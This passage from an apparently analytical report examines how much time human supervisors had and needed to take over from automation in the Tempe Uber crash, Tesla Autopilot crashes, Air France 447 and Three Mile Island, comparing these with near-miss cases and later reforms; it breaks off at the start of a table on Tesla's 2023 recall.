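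Identifying a false belief also does not explain why people hold on to it. Bredereke and Lankenau cite the critics Hourizi and Johnson, who argue that many automation surprises involve more than losing track of a mode. They say people also tend to notice the signs that confirm the mode they already have in mind. Zewe's response to the hot discharge pipe at Three Mile Island fits this account, because once he believed the valve was shut, he interpreted later evidence to match.

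## Handover timing: how many seconds supervisors had and needed

A supervisor who misreads the automation can still prevent an accident if there is time to discover the mistake and correct it. A handover succeeds only if

*T* > *n* + *u* + *d* + *i* + *m*

Here *T* is the time from the first usable sign of trouble to the accident if nobody acts. The supervisor takes *n* to notice the sign, *u* to understand it, *d* to decide what to do and *i* to make the control input. The machine then takes *m* to respond, for example as a car brakes or an aircraft's nose comes down. The supervisor's time budget is *T* − *m*.

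Experiments usually measure takeover time, which runs from the warning, or from when the hazard becomes visible, to the first control input. This covers all four of the supervisor's steps only if the person understands the problem before acting. Someone who grabs the controls before working out the problem has a short takeover time but may still run out of time.

### The budget in Tempe

The NTSB published enough measurements to calculate how many seconds the supervisor had in the Uber crash. Except for the agency's own estimates, the available times and impact speeds below are calculations from those measurements, not NTSB findings.

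For a car that brakes at a steady rate,

time budget = *D*/*v* − *v*/(2*b*)

where *D* is the distance to the hazard, *v* is the car's speed and *b* is the rate at which braking reduces that speed. The first term is the time the car would take to reach the hazard without braking. The second is the time the driver loses because the car needs room to stop.

Uber's car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second. Police tests on that stretch of road measured average braking of 0.92 g, which slows a car by 29.6 feet per second each second. At that rate the car needed about 2.2 seconds and 70 feet to stop.

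The car came out of a curve 243 feet from the point of impact. The NTSB used this as one starting point because drivers in a curve do not usually look outside their own lane, so even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg before then. At a steady 44 mph, the car would have reached her about 3.8 seconds later. Subtracting 1.1 seconds for braking leaves about 2.7 seconds for the driver to notice her and start braking.

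The NTSB's own figure for the time the driver had to react was 1.9 seconds. It appears to have subtracted the whole stopping time, about two seconds, from the 3.9 seconds before impact. This understates the time available, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same ground. The car would have needed 2.2 seconds to cover its last 70 feet while braking, but 1.1 seconds at full speed, so braking reduces the driver's time to react by only 1.1 seconds.

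| Time from leaving the curve to full braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.9 seconds | The car stops about 50 feet short |
| 2.5 seconds | The car stops about 11 feet short |
| 3.0 seconds | The car hits her at about 24 mph |
| 3.5 seconds | The car hits her at about 38 mph |

If the driver brakes after 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5, a safe stop becomes a collision at almost the speed of the real one. A braking car loses most of its speed in the last part of its stopping distance, so a driver who brakes slightly too late still hits hard. The table's figures are for a driver who brakes fully at once, which many people would not do. They also leave out the extra time a slowing car would have given Herzberg to walk clear.

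Vasquez looked up about 1 second before impact, when the car was roughly 60 feet from Herzberg and needed about 66 feet to stop. If she had braked fully at that instant, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but at about 13 mph instead of 39. This estimate is sensitive to the rounding of "about 1 second", because another tenth of a second would have given the car nearly all the room it needed. But Vasquez needed time to react, and the car would have covered most of the distance before she could press the brake.

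Uber's software delayed emergency braking for one second, partly to let the driver take over. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, braking had to start in less than a tenth of a second to stop the car in time, and the software had already calculated that the car could no longer steer around Herzberg. Unless the driver was already responding when the delay began, she could only have made the collision less severe.

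In Volvo's simulation, the car's own collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, which gave a driver less than 1.5 seconds to begin full braking. The simulated car began braking by itself 1.4 seconds before impact.

Speed also affected how much time a driver had. The car had accelerated from 35 mph shortly before the crash because the speed limit rose. At 35 mph, the same 243 feet would have given a driver about 3.9 seconds.

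### Measured takeover times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times under different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, almost exactly the 2.7 seconds the supervisor had in Tempe.

The range is wide because the studies asked drivers to do very different things. In one, drivers braked for an obvious red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. The longest average, almost 20 seconds, came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

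To isolate individual causes, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
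| A warning instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A warning with sound instead of a visual one alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect, although some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

The estimated effect of a handheld device on takeover time depends on the method. In a statistical model that allowed for other differences between the studies, the estimate is an increase of about half a second, from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds, which is less than half the figure in the table. In Tempe, even half a second could have determined whether the car stopped in time.

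People also take longer to take over when they are given more time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found these average takeover times for the four most common time budgets.

| Time budget | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

Drivers with more time check their mirrors and adjust their posture before they take over, so a long takeover time may reflect care rather than a lack of ability. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for non-critical takeovers. The slowest of these drivers could perhaps have acted much faster in an emergency, but the figures do not show by how much.

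Average response times are a poor basis for deciding how much time is safe. If a car gave every driver the average time, a large share would respond too late. Crashes come from the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and an experiment with 20 or 100 people will rarely include such a driver. The studies also left out people who never reacted, which makes the averages too short. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, and practice makes people faster.

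Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, which could have lengthened the measured response times, because someone who knows that a crash will not hurt has less reason to hurry. Earlier reviews had suggested that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds seems adequate. Zhang and colleagues declined to set a safe limit from their data.

### A fast first input can be a bad one

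In many studies, takeover time ends when the driver turns the steering wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A driver can do either without understanding the situation or avoiding the hazard. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes a successful takeover as regaining awareness of the situation, interpreting the system's request and physically returning to the controls. Timing the driver's first input reliably measures only the physical return.

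A driver's early and later responses may also depend on different things. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and operated the mode switch sooner. But awareness added little to explaining their takeover time, which depended more on another measure of the driver's state, so looking up quickly is weak evidence that a driver is ready to act.

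Some studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers under heavy mental workload or with little time to take over responded fast but dangerously, braking or steering too hard. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because people act fastest in the most urgent situations. They recommend also reporting measures such as how close the car came to a collision and how sharply it braked or swerved.

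Air France 447 shows the same problem in an aircraft. The junior copilot responded within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, which was quick by the usual measure, but his first inputs included the pull on the stick that started the climb. He needed to correct the roll gently and leave the pitch almost unchanged, so a slower, smaller input would have been better.

At Three Mile Island, Frederick also cut the emergency cooling quickly, although he had no need to hurry and leaving it running would have been safer.

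### Handovers with and without a warning

Without an alarm, the supervisor has to discover the problem, which can take any length of time. Earlier in the trip, Vasquez took control three seconds after an alert, but the car gave her no comparable warning about Herzberg. At 44 mph, a car would have covered about 1,700 feet during her longest look down.

Uber's system warned the driver before handovers it could anticipate. When the car was about to leave its mapped route, it sounded an alert before disengaging. If the driver did not respond, it sounded another and began to slow down. For a sudden fault, such as a sensor error, the alert came at the moment of disengagement. All these warnings depended on the software detecting that it could not continue. In Tempe the sensors worked and the software reported no failure, so the system gave no alert until the collision was almost certain.

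In most takeover experiments, drivers are warned that they need to take over. Of the 520 mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from conditions with a warning. When conditions with and without a warning were compared within the same study, drivers took over faster with one. Across all studies, the average was shorter without a warning, at 2.40 seconds against 2.75, but studies with a warning more often used higher levels of automation, gave drivers something else to do and allowed them more time. Comparisons within the same study remove most of these differences.

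The gain of 0.58 seconds probably understates the benefit of a warning. It is the difference between average times for people who responded, but an alarm may help most those who would otherwise not have responded at all. In many of the frontal Tesla crashes, the logs show no braking or steering before impact, so those drivers have no takeover time to include in an average.

An alarm shortens only the time needed to notice a problem. On Air France 447, the alert worked, and the copilots identified the loss of airspeed readings within 11 seconds. They still had to connect the fault messages and find the right procedure without help from the alert.

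The operators at Three Mile Island were already at the controls, overriding automatic cooling that was working, so an alarm calling them there could not have helped.

### Ten seconds' warning under UN rules

Regulators require a minimum warning period for some cars. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which control steering and speed at up to 130 km/h. A driver may activate one only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions. Unlike Autopilot, the system must handle the driving by itself until it asks the driver to take over.

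The handover works as follows:

1. The system issues a "transition demand", which tells the driver to take control. It continues to drive and switches off any film or other entertainment on the car's own displays.
2. Within 4 seconds, the warning becomes stronger.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a stop. It may start this no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand.
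4. The car slows down gently, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, with its hazard lights on.

At 130 km/h, a car would travel about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. Stopping at the maximum normal rate would take another 9 seconds and about 160 metres. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough to stop the car before that point without the driver's help. If the car held its speed for the 10 seconds before braking, the demand would have to come more than half a kilometre before the exit.

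The 10 seconds are not guaranteed. For an unexpected hazard such as roadworks or a fallen load, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the hazard, which may be less than 10 seconds away. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop at once. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake by itself, as hard as necessary, or steer to avoid it.

The UN rules assign emergencies to the car and leave the driver with problems that can usually wait, whereas Uber relied on the driver in emergencies, when there was least time. The rules also require the car to check continually that the driver is available, by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it cannot, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

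Ten seconds is well above most of the average takeover times in the experiments, but some drivers will need longer or never respond. Their safety depends on the automatic stop that follows. But the UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* describes a vehicle stopping in its lane as a danger to traffic coming up behind, and treats the manoeuvre as a last resort.

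The rules for new cars may soon change. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, which will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) records a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they gain approval under the new rules.

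### From 2.7 seconds to an hour and a half

The supervisors in the four cases had very different amounts of time. The table includes two of the Tesla crashes.

| Case | First usable sign | Last chance to prevent the accident | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The car leaves the curve with Herzberg in view | Full braking 70 feet before impact | About 2.7 seconds |
| Tesla, Mountain View | Autosteer starts steering towards the barrier | Shortly before impact | Less than 5.9 seconds |
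| Tesla, Williston | The truck comes into view | Latest effective braking or steering | Up to 10.4 seconds |
| Air France 447 | The autopilot disconnects | Some time after the continuous stall warning begins | At least 46 seconds, probably less than 100 |
| Three Mile Island | Pressure falls while the water level rises | The last coolant pumps stop | More than an hour and a half |

The end points for the two longer cases are less certain. On Air France 447, the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the crew could still have recovered then by lowering the nose. By the time the captain returned 51 seconds later, the stall was probably too deep for most crews to recover from. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve stayed open for more than two hours, but the core was probably already being damaged toward the end of that time.

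The operators at Three Mile Island had roughly 2,000 times as long to respond as the driver in Tempe, which suggests that lack of time was not their main problem. In the cars, most of the available time went on noticing the obstacle, and a supervisor who looked up in time would usually have known to brake or steer. The operators at Three Mile Island noticed many signs of trouble early but did not understand them, and there was no guarantee that they would do so by any particular time.

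At Three Mile Island, an hour and a half was not enough for the operators to work out what was happening, because they interpreted each new sign to fit their mistaken belief that the valve was shut. With the same displays and the same belief, extra time mostly gave them more chances to repeat the mistake. This weakens one part of Bainbridge's scheme for matching the supervisor's role to the speed of the failure. She thought that a person could work out what was happening if the process could safely be left for several minutes.

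In both of the longer cases, the supervisors' own early actions also created the deadline. The leak at Three Mile Island threatened the core because the operators had cut the cooling, and Air France 447 approached a stall because the junior copilot had pulled the nose up. In the road crashes, the deadline was the moment the car would reach the obstacle, and waiting could only make things worse. Acting as soon as possible is therefore a good rule for a driver approaching a truck, but a bad one for a reactor operator whose automatic cooling is running.

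Extra time can still help if it brings new information or someone who does not share the supervisors' initial belief. Accounts conflict on how the block valve came to be closed, but a newcomer may have prompted it, either Rogers with a question on the telephone or a supervisor arriving for the next shift with a suggestion. If either did, a newcomer helped correct a fault that the operators had missed for two hours. However, Kunder and the captain of Air France 447 also arrived partway through, and neither identified the problem in time.

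## Cases in which supervisors caught the same fault

Investigators write long reports on accidents and much shorter ones, if any, on faults that somebody caught in time. A reader who sees only the accident reports may take a skipped procedure or a discounted warning for the cause, because it was there before the crash. But such a feature helps to explain accidents only if it is more common in them than in similar events that ended safely. In other words, the ratio

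*P*(feature | accident) / *P*(feature | safe outcome)

has to be well above 1. If crews who landed safely skipped the procedure just as often, the ratio is close to 1, and skipping the procedure does not explain why one crew crashed.

The few good comparisons include two other reactors with a stuck relief valve, 13 flights that lost their airspeed readings, and one earlier alert on the night of the Tempe crash. A single case can show that a fault was possible to catch or that a mistake does not always end in disaster, but these samples are too small to show how often supervisors succeed.

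### Davis-Besse, 24 September 1977

Davis-Besse, near Toledo, Ohio, had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor like the one at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a false signal in a safety system closed a feedwater valve at Davis-Besse, cutting off water to one of the two steam generators. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. A relay was missing from the valve's control circuit.

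An operator shut down the reactor by hand. Within six minutes the pressure had fallen so far that the coolant could boil, and the water level in the pressuriser rose to its maximum. The crew cut the emergency injection, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did.

| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power at the start | 9% | 97% |
| Pressuriser level | Rose to the top of the range | Rose to the top of the range |
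| Emergency injection | Cut by the crew | Cut by the crew |
| Time until someone closed the block valve | 20 to 25 minutes | About 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Core damage | None | Severe |

Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, described the event decades later in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He recalled that five licensed operators were involved in the decision to stop the injection and that none of them objected. Even after the crew understood why the level was so high, their training made them reluctant to restart the injection.

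The low power gave the crew at Davis-Besse a larger margin. The heat left after shutdown is roughly proportional to the earlier output, so the crew had about a tenth as much to remove. But low power probably does not explain why the core survived, because closing the block valve after 25 minutes would probably have saved the core at Three Mile Island too.

The more important difference was how quickly the supervisor worked out what was wrong. Derivan thinks he had more time to reflect than the crew at Three Mile Island. He stayed back from the controls while his crew dealt with smaller problems, and his manager took over one of the pump panels. Although other problems kept interrupting him, he noticed that the pressure had stopped falling and eventually connected this with the high level. He also believes it helped that this was his first emergency shutdown at a commercial plant, because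 he had no habits from earlier shutdowns and became suspicious when the plant did not behave as he had been trained to expect.

His account makes the number of alarms a less convincing explanation for Three Mile Island. About 300 of the 800 alarms in his control room were flashing within five minutes, at least as many as the operators at Three Mile Island faced. Alarms may still have slowed both crews, but one supervisor found the fault despite them. Having somebody free to think while others dealt with the alarms may have mattered more.

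Derivan has a personal stake in his account. An official inquiry into Three Mile Island accused him by name of operator error, and he wants to show that the training was at fault. He is also explaining his own success long after the event. But he admits that his crew made the same mistake as the operators at Three Mile Island. Because he and the inquiry agree on that point, it is better supported than his account of what made him suspicious.

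### Why the warnings went nowhere

Derivan blames a gap in what Babcock & Wilcox understood about its own reactors. The company's rule was to cut injection when the pressuriser level rose too high. This was correct for a leak from a water-filled part of the loop, but not for a steam leak from the top of the pressuriser, such as one caused by a stuck relief valve. Trainees who let the level rise too far in a simulated leak failed the company's exam. A former operations manager at another Babcock & Wilcox plant, replying to Derivan's article, remembered the same rule and gave the limit as 290 inches.

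On 1 November 1977 a Babcock & Wilcox employee named Kelly wrote a memo about the operators' decision to stop the injection at Davis-Besse. He recommended guidelines for operators, but he asked his colleagues only for their "thoughts" and did not explain that boiling had pushed the level up. Nine days later a colleague named Walters, who had talked to the training department, replied that the crew had responded correctly given their training. Walters assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, although they had just moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse.

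The senior engineer's more forceful warning in early 1978 did not reach the operators either. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the Three Mile Island accident, and the company had not told its customers.

The official follow-up concentrated on equipment. One NRC notice listed the event under "valve malfunctions" and reported that the pressure had fallen from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes. The corrective actions in the NRC's record of the event were to monitor the safety system for false signals, plan better alarms for it and install the missing relay. None of these showed operators at other plants how to recognize a stuck relief valve. Derivan says NRC staff did object to his plant's report because it did not call the decision to stop the injection an error. The colleague who wrote most of the report had been in the control room and still thought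 the decision was right.

An earlier case occurred at Beznau in Switzerland on 20 August 1974. One of the plant's two turbines shut down, the valves that should have released the excess steam failed to open, and a relief valve stuck open. Steam formed in the pipes leaving the reactor, and the pressuriser level was above the top of its range for three to five minutes, according to a later NRC staff memo. The operator isolated the stuck relief valve.

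Beznau helps in judging how much reactor power mattered, because the operator there dealt with a stuck valve without the advantage of a reactor at very low power. According to a report reproduced by the NRC, the plant's turbines had been producing 137 and 177 megawatts of electricity, which was most of its capacity. But the plant came from a different manufacturer, Westinghouse, and the event was much shorter, so it is weak evidence of how the operators at Three Mile Island should have performed.

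Westinghouse wrote an internal report on Beznau within two weeks. Its staff had at least recorded the steam and the high level, which weakens Derivan's claim that Westinghouse did not understand this kind of leak either. American operators did not benefit from the report at the time. The NRC sent it to every company licensed to run a power reactor in the United States with a letter titled *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences*, dated 25 September 1979, five years after the event and six months after Three Mile Island.

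### Thirteen other flights with false airspeeds

The BEA looked for earlier cases in which Airbus A330s and similar A340s had temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. It studied 13 for which it had recorded data and crew reports. The autopilot disconnected in all 13, as it did on Air France 447, and every crew kept control.

In the other events, the aircraft generally stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from five deliberate descents of up to 3,500 feet. Air France 447 climbed about 3,000 feet in a minute, although nobody had decided to climb. The false readings lasted for up to 3 minutes and 20 seconds in the other events, but the captain's display on Air France 447 was correct again after about half a minute.

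The stall warning sounded in nine of the 13 events. The five deliberate descents followed a warning, but many crews thought the warnings were false. Disbelieving a brief warning did not cause an accident on those flights, because the crews had kept the aircraft close to its original speed and altitude. On Air France 447, the aircraft had climbed and slowed by the time the continuous warning began, so the same disbelief was much more dangerous.

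These crews did not generally follow the unreliable-airspeed procedure either. They left the flight directors on, did not quickly take manual control of the thrust, and did not set the pitch the procedure called for. Four crews did not recognise that they had an airspeed problem, whereas the copilots of Air France 447 recognised theirs within 11 seconds.

The missed procedure therefore cannot by itself explain why Air France 447 crashed, though using it might have prevented the accident. Air France 447 differed from the other flights in its pilot's large, sustained pull on the stick. Most of the other crews kept the aircraft roughly level until the readings returned.

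The flight director's bars reappeared on the other flights too, without leading those crews into a stall. On Air France 447, the bars' new target seems to have come from the aircraft's rate of climb, so they would probably have been harmless if the aircraft had still been flying level.

The study shows that ordinary crews could handle the fault, but 13 successes cannot show that nearly all crews would. Even if one crew in five lost control in this situation, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that 13 crews picked at random would all keep it (0.8¹³ = 0.055). The 13 were also not a random sample, since the BEA could study only events that crews had reported and for which data survived.

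### The same driver, 19 minutes earlier

About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, an alert sounded and Vasquez took control three seconds later. Her response then can be compared with her behaviour when the car reached Herzberg, because her training, character and tiredness were almost the same. Her Hulu account had already been streaming for more than 20 minutes when the alert sounded, so the programme did not stop her from responding to a sound.

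Her quick response to the earlier alert does not show how well she would have dealt with a pedestrian. She only had to take over the driving then, but near Herzberg she would have had to look up, find the hazard and brake hard. She also might not have responded as quickly a second time.

By a rough estimate, a driver who took three seconds to respond would have needed to hear an alert at least 4.1 seconds before impact. To stop in time from 44 mph, the driver had to begin full braking about 1.1 seconds before the car would otherwise have reached Herzberg.

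| When the alert sounds | Result if full braking begins 3 seconds later |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact, when the radar first detected Herzberg | The car stops about 95 feet short |
| 4.1 seconds | The car only just stops in time |
| 2.5 seconds, as in Volvo's simulation of its own warning | The car hits her before braking begins |
| 1.2 seconds, when the software registered an emergency | The car hits her before braking begins |

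At 4.2 seconds before impact, the software still predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was, so it would not have sounded an alert even under a rule that the car must warn the driver of every emergency. An alert at that point would have required both such a rule and software that detected the danger about three seconds sooner.

### How often drivers step in on real roads

Naturalistic studies record people's ordinary driving in their own or borrowed cars, so they include the many occasions when a driver steps in and no crash follows. An early and much-cited example from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), in which Fridman, Brown and colleagues examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off in Tesla owners' cars. They classed 8,682 of these as responses to tricky situations, and concluded that the drivers' trust in Autopilot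 did not appear to stop them from supervising it effectively.

This is good evidence that drivers often supervise Autopilot as they should, and crash investigations could not have provided it. But the MIT study has the opposite bias to an accident report. It mainly looked at moments when drivers switched Autopilot off, and a driver who fails to notice a hazard usually leaves it on. If no crash follows, the failure is easy to miss.

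Even a perfect record over 8,682 situations would not rule out serious failures. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 per cent confidence), which here is one in 2,900. At that rate, a driver who met ten such situations a week would fail about once every five and a half years. Most of those failures might do no harm, but with hundreds of thousands of drivers on the road, some would end in a crash. The MIT result is therefore compatible with NHTSA's finding that most drivers in the Autopilot crashes reacted late or not at all.

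In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), Morando, Gershon and colleagues used MIT's recordings to analyse drivers' glances around 290 non-critical takeovers on highways. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than during manual driving. The most frequent kind were glances down or towards the centre of the dashboard that were unrelated to driving, and 22 per cent of these lasted more than two seconds. The drivers still took over successfully, but in an emergency a glance that long would use up much of the time available.

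Drivers' habits can also change quickly. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to 20 people for *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). Drivers whose cars had automatic steering were more than twice as likely after a month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone. Only about half of the participants had that system, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But the increase is worrying for the MIT result, because a driver's good record in the first weeks may not last.

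### Two newcomers, and a third

A newcomer seems likely to catch a fault that others have missed, because he has not spent hours defending a wrong idea. According to an account published by the National Academies, a shift supervisor who arrived two hours into the Three Mile Island accident concluded within 20 minutes that the relief valve was stuck open, which others had missed.

The supervisor's own account is less tidy. Brian Mehler told investigators what he had done in the NRC's *IE TMI Investigation Interview of Mr. Brian A. Mehler* (1979), seven weeks after the accident. Someone had called him at home at about 5:00 a.m., which was normal after a shutdown, and he reached the plant at about 5:45 or 6:00. He then reasoned as follows:

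1. The pressure was about 900 psi and steady, but the pressuriser was full. He concluded that steam had formed in the pipes carrying hot coolant out of the reactor.
2. Two things could be keeping the pressure down. Either a valve was open or the pressuriser's heaters were not working.
3. The heaters' circuit breakers had tripped before, so a colleague went to check them. They were all closed, which made an open valve more likely.
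4. Mehler called up the temperatures of the discharge pipes on the computer. The reading for the relief valve was about 26 degrees higher than those for the two safety valves beside it.
5. He told Scheimann to close the block valve, and the pressure began to recover.

Mehler chose the right action, but his diagnosis was only partly correct, because he thought the relief valve was just "weeping", or leaking slightly. This could explain why the crew did not restore full injection for almost another hour, since a slight leak would not have suggested that the reactor had lost a third of its coolant. He said he had not checked the injection flow, the drain tank or the sump.

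After Mehler gave the order, the crew told him they had already checked the same temperatures and seen no difference between them. Mehler suggested that hot fluid from the relief valve had warmed all the sensors through a shared pipe, but he stressed that this was a guess. His account supports Frederick's statement that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the valve, but it does not settle whose idea it was, because Rogers also remembered asking about it by telephone.

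The captain of Air France 447 faced a much harder problem than Mehler when he returned to the cockpit. The plant was fairly steady when Mehler arrived, and he had time to send a colleague to check one possibility while he checked another, whereas the captain had 2 minutes and 46 seconds before the aircraft hit the sea. Mehler could also try his idea at little risk, because the crew could reopen the block valve if closing it did not help. To recover, the captain would have had to get the copilots to push the nose far down and hold it there while the aircraft was already falling, and lowering the nose at times set off the stall warning again.

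George Kunder is a better comparison with Mehler, because he had more than an hour in the same control room and did not infer from the same readings that a valve was open. Mehler had heard of steam forming in the same pipes on another shift, probably while the plant was heating up, whereas the combination of readings was new to Kunder. Mehler may have succeeded because he recognised the pattern, not simply because he was new to the problem. Only one of the three newcomers succeeded, so chance could also explain the result.

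## What was changed afterwards and whether it worked

Regulators and companies changed equipment, training and rules after all four cases. Some changes made the sign of a fault clearer or removed the fault. Others trained supervisors, pressed them to pay attention or gave them less to do. It is hard to tell how well the changes worked, because such accidents were already rare and several changes usually came at once.

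### Clearer signals in reactor control rooms

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required American plants to show in the control room whether a relief valve was actually open, using either a sensor on the valve or a measurement of flow in the discharge pipe. Plants also had to install an instrument showing how close the coolant was to boiling, so operators no longer had to work this out from separate pressure and temperature readings. Another display showed the most important safety readings in one place.

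Emergency procedures also changed to start from symptoms such as falling pressure, so operators no longer had to identify the accident before they could choose the right procedure. Each shift gained a technical adviser with engineering training who did not operate the controls. Derivan thought a similar arrangement had helped him at Davis-Besse in 1977, when he stood back while his crew dealt with the smaller problems.

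Davis-Besse provided a partial test of the changes in June 1985, when the plant lost its feedwater for several minutes and its relief valve stuck open again. An operator soon closed the block valve, and the core was undamaged. But stuck relief valves were notorious by then, so the quick response is only weak evidence that the new indicators helped.

The national record is encouraging but weak evidence that the reforms worked. No American power reactor has suffered severe core damage since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years, compared with roughly 400 reactor-years before it. But if the risk had never changed and one such accident was going to happen in those 4,400 reactor-years, the chance of it falling in the first 400 would be about 9 per cent. The reforms probably helped, but the record doesn't show how much of the effect came from better displays and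 how much from better training and procedures.

### New probes and new training for pilots

In August 2009 Europe's aviation regulator ordered airlines flying A330s and A340s to replace any Pitot probes of the model used on Air France 447. Air France had begun replacing its probes just before the accident and finished within two weeks after it. A better probe helps regardless of how tired, distracted or badly trained the crew is, but it may still become blocked in some clouds.

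The absence of a second crash is weak evidence that the new probes worked. All 13 earlier crews that the BEA studied kept control after losing their airspeed readings, so nearly every flight would probably have ended safely with the old probes too. A useful test would compare how often aircraft lost their airspeed readings per flying hour before and after the change, but there is little public evidence of that kind.

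Training changed more slowly. A US rule issued in 2013 gave airlines until 2019 to start training pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed. Another 2009 stall accident, the crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo, did more to prompt the rule than Air France 447 did. European regulators introduced similar training and added preparation for surprise. The standard response to a stall also changed. Pilots now lower the nose first and treat thrust as secondary.

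These changes address gaps in what the copilots of Air France 447 had learned, but it is hard to show that they prevent accidents. Pilots who practise stall recovery in a simulator generally get better at it in the simulator. Surprise is harder to reproduce. Air France pilots had felt little of it in their old unreliable-airspeed exercise because they knew what was coming. Instructors can vary the fault and its timing, but pilots in a scheduled training session still expect something to go wrong.

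### Less reliance on Uber's test drivers

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. The NTSB recorded the changes.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking | Off while Uber's system drove | On |
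| Response to an emergency | One-second pause, then no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | Immediate braking, even if it can only soften the impact |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Never assigned the goal of crossing | Can be assigned the goal of crossing |
| Earlier positions when an object's label changes | Discarded | Kept |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Check on the driver's attention | Infrequent video reviews | A camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |

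Uber had given two technical reasons for switching off the Volvo system, and its engineers solved both problems within nine months. They moved Uber's radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both send a command to brake.

To estimate the effect, Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 290 feet away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. The car needed only about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph.

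The simulation shows that the changes fixed the faults that killed Herzberg. It is much weaker evidence that the car had become safe, because Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew what the software had to recognise. The next dangerous situation might involve something Uber's engineers had not thought of.

The lower speed gave drivers more time to brake, even for hazards nobody had anticipated. At 25 mph, with the same brakes, the car could stop in about 23 feet. If it had come out of the curve on Mill Avenue at that speed, an attentive driver would have had about 6 seconds to begin full braking, compared with 2.7 seconds at 44 mph. However, Uber could no longer test how the system handled faster roads.

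Uber gradually shortened the one-second pause before removing it, and reported no increase in the false alarms that the pause was meant to control. But it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, and a false alarm at 45 mph could do more harm.

Uber gave the second person in the car two jobs, recording events and keeping watch alongside the driver. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. These measures reversed decisions that the NTSB had criticised, but Uber reported no figures on whether drivers looked away less. It could have collected them, since the new camera sent a report to a supervisor each time a driver looked away for several seconds. Uber sold its self-driving division in a deal announced in December 2020, so there is no long record of how the new arrangements performed.

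The NTSB (2019) wanted similar safeguards at other companies. It asked NHTSA to require a safety assessment from every company testing such cars on public roads, and to check whether each plan included adequate monitoring of the driver. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for inattentive drivers, and to have experts review each application before granting a permit. The NTSB can recommend such rules but cannot impose them.

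### The Autopilot recall

Tesla carried out its December 2023 recall of 2,031,220 cars with a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes five changes.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
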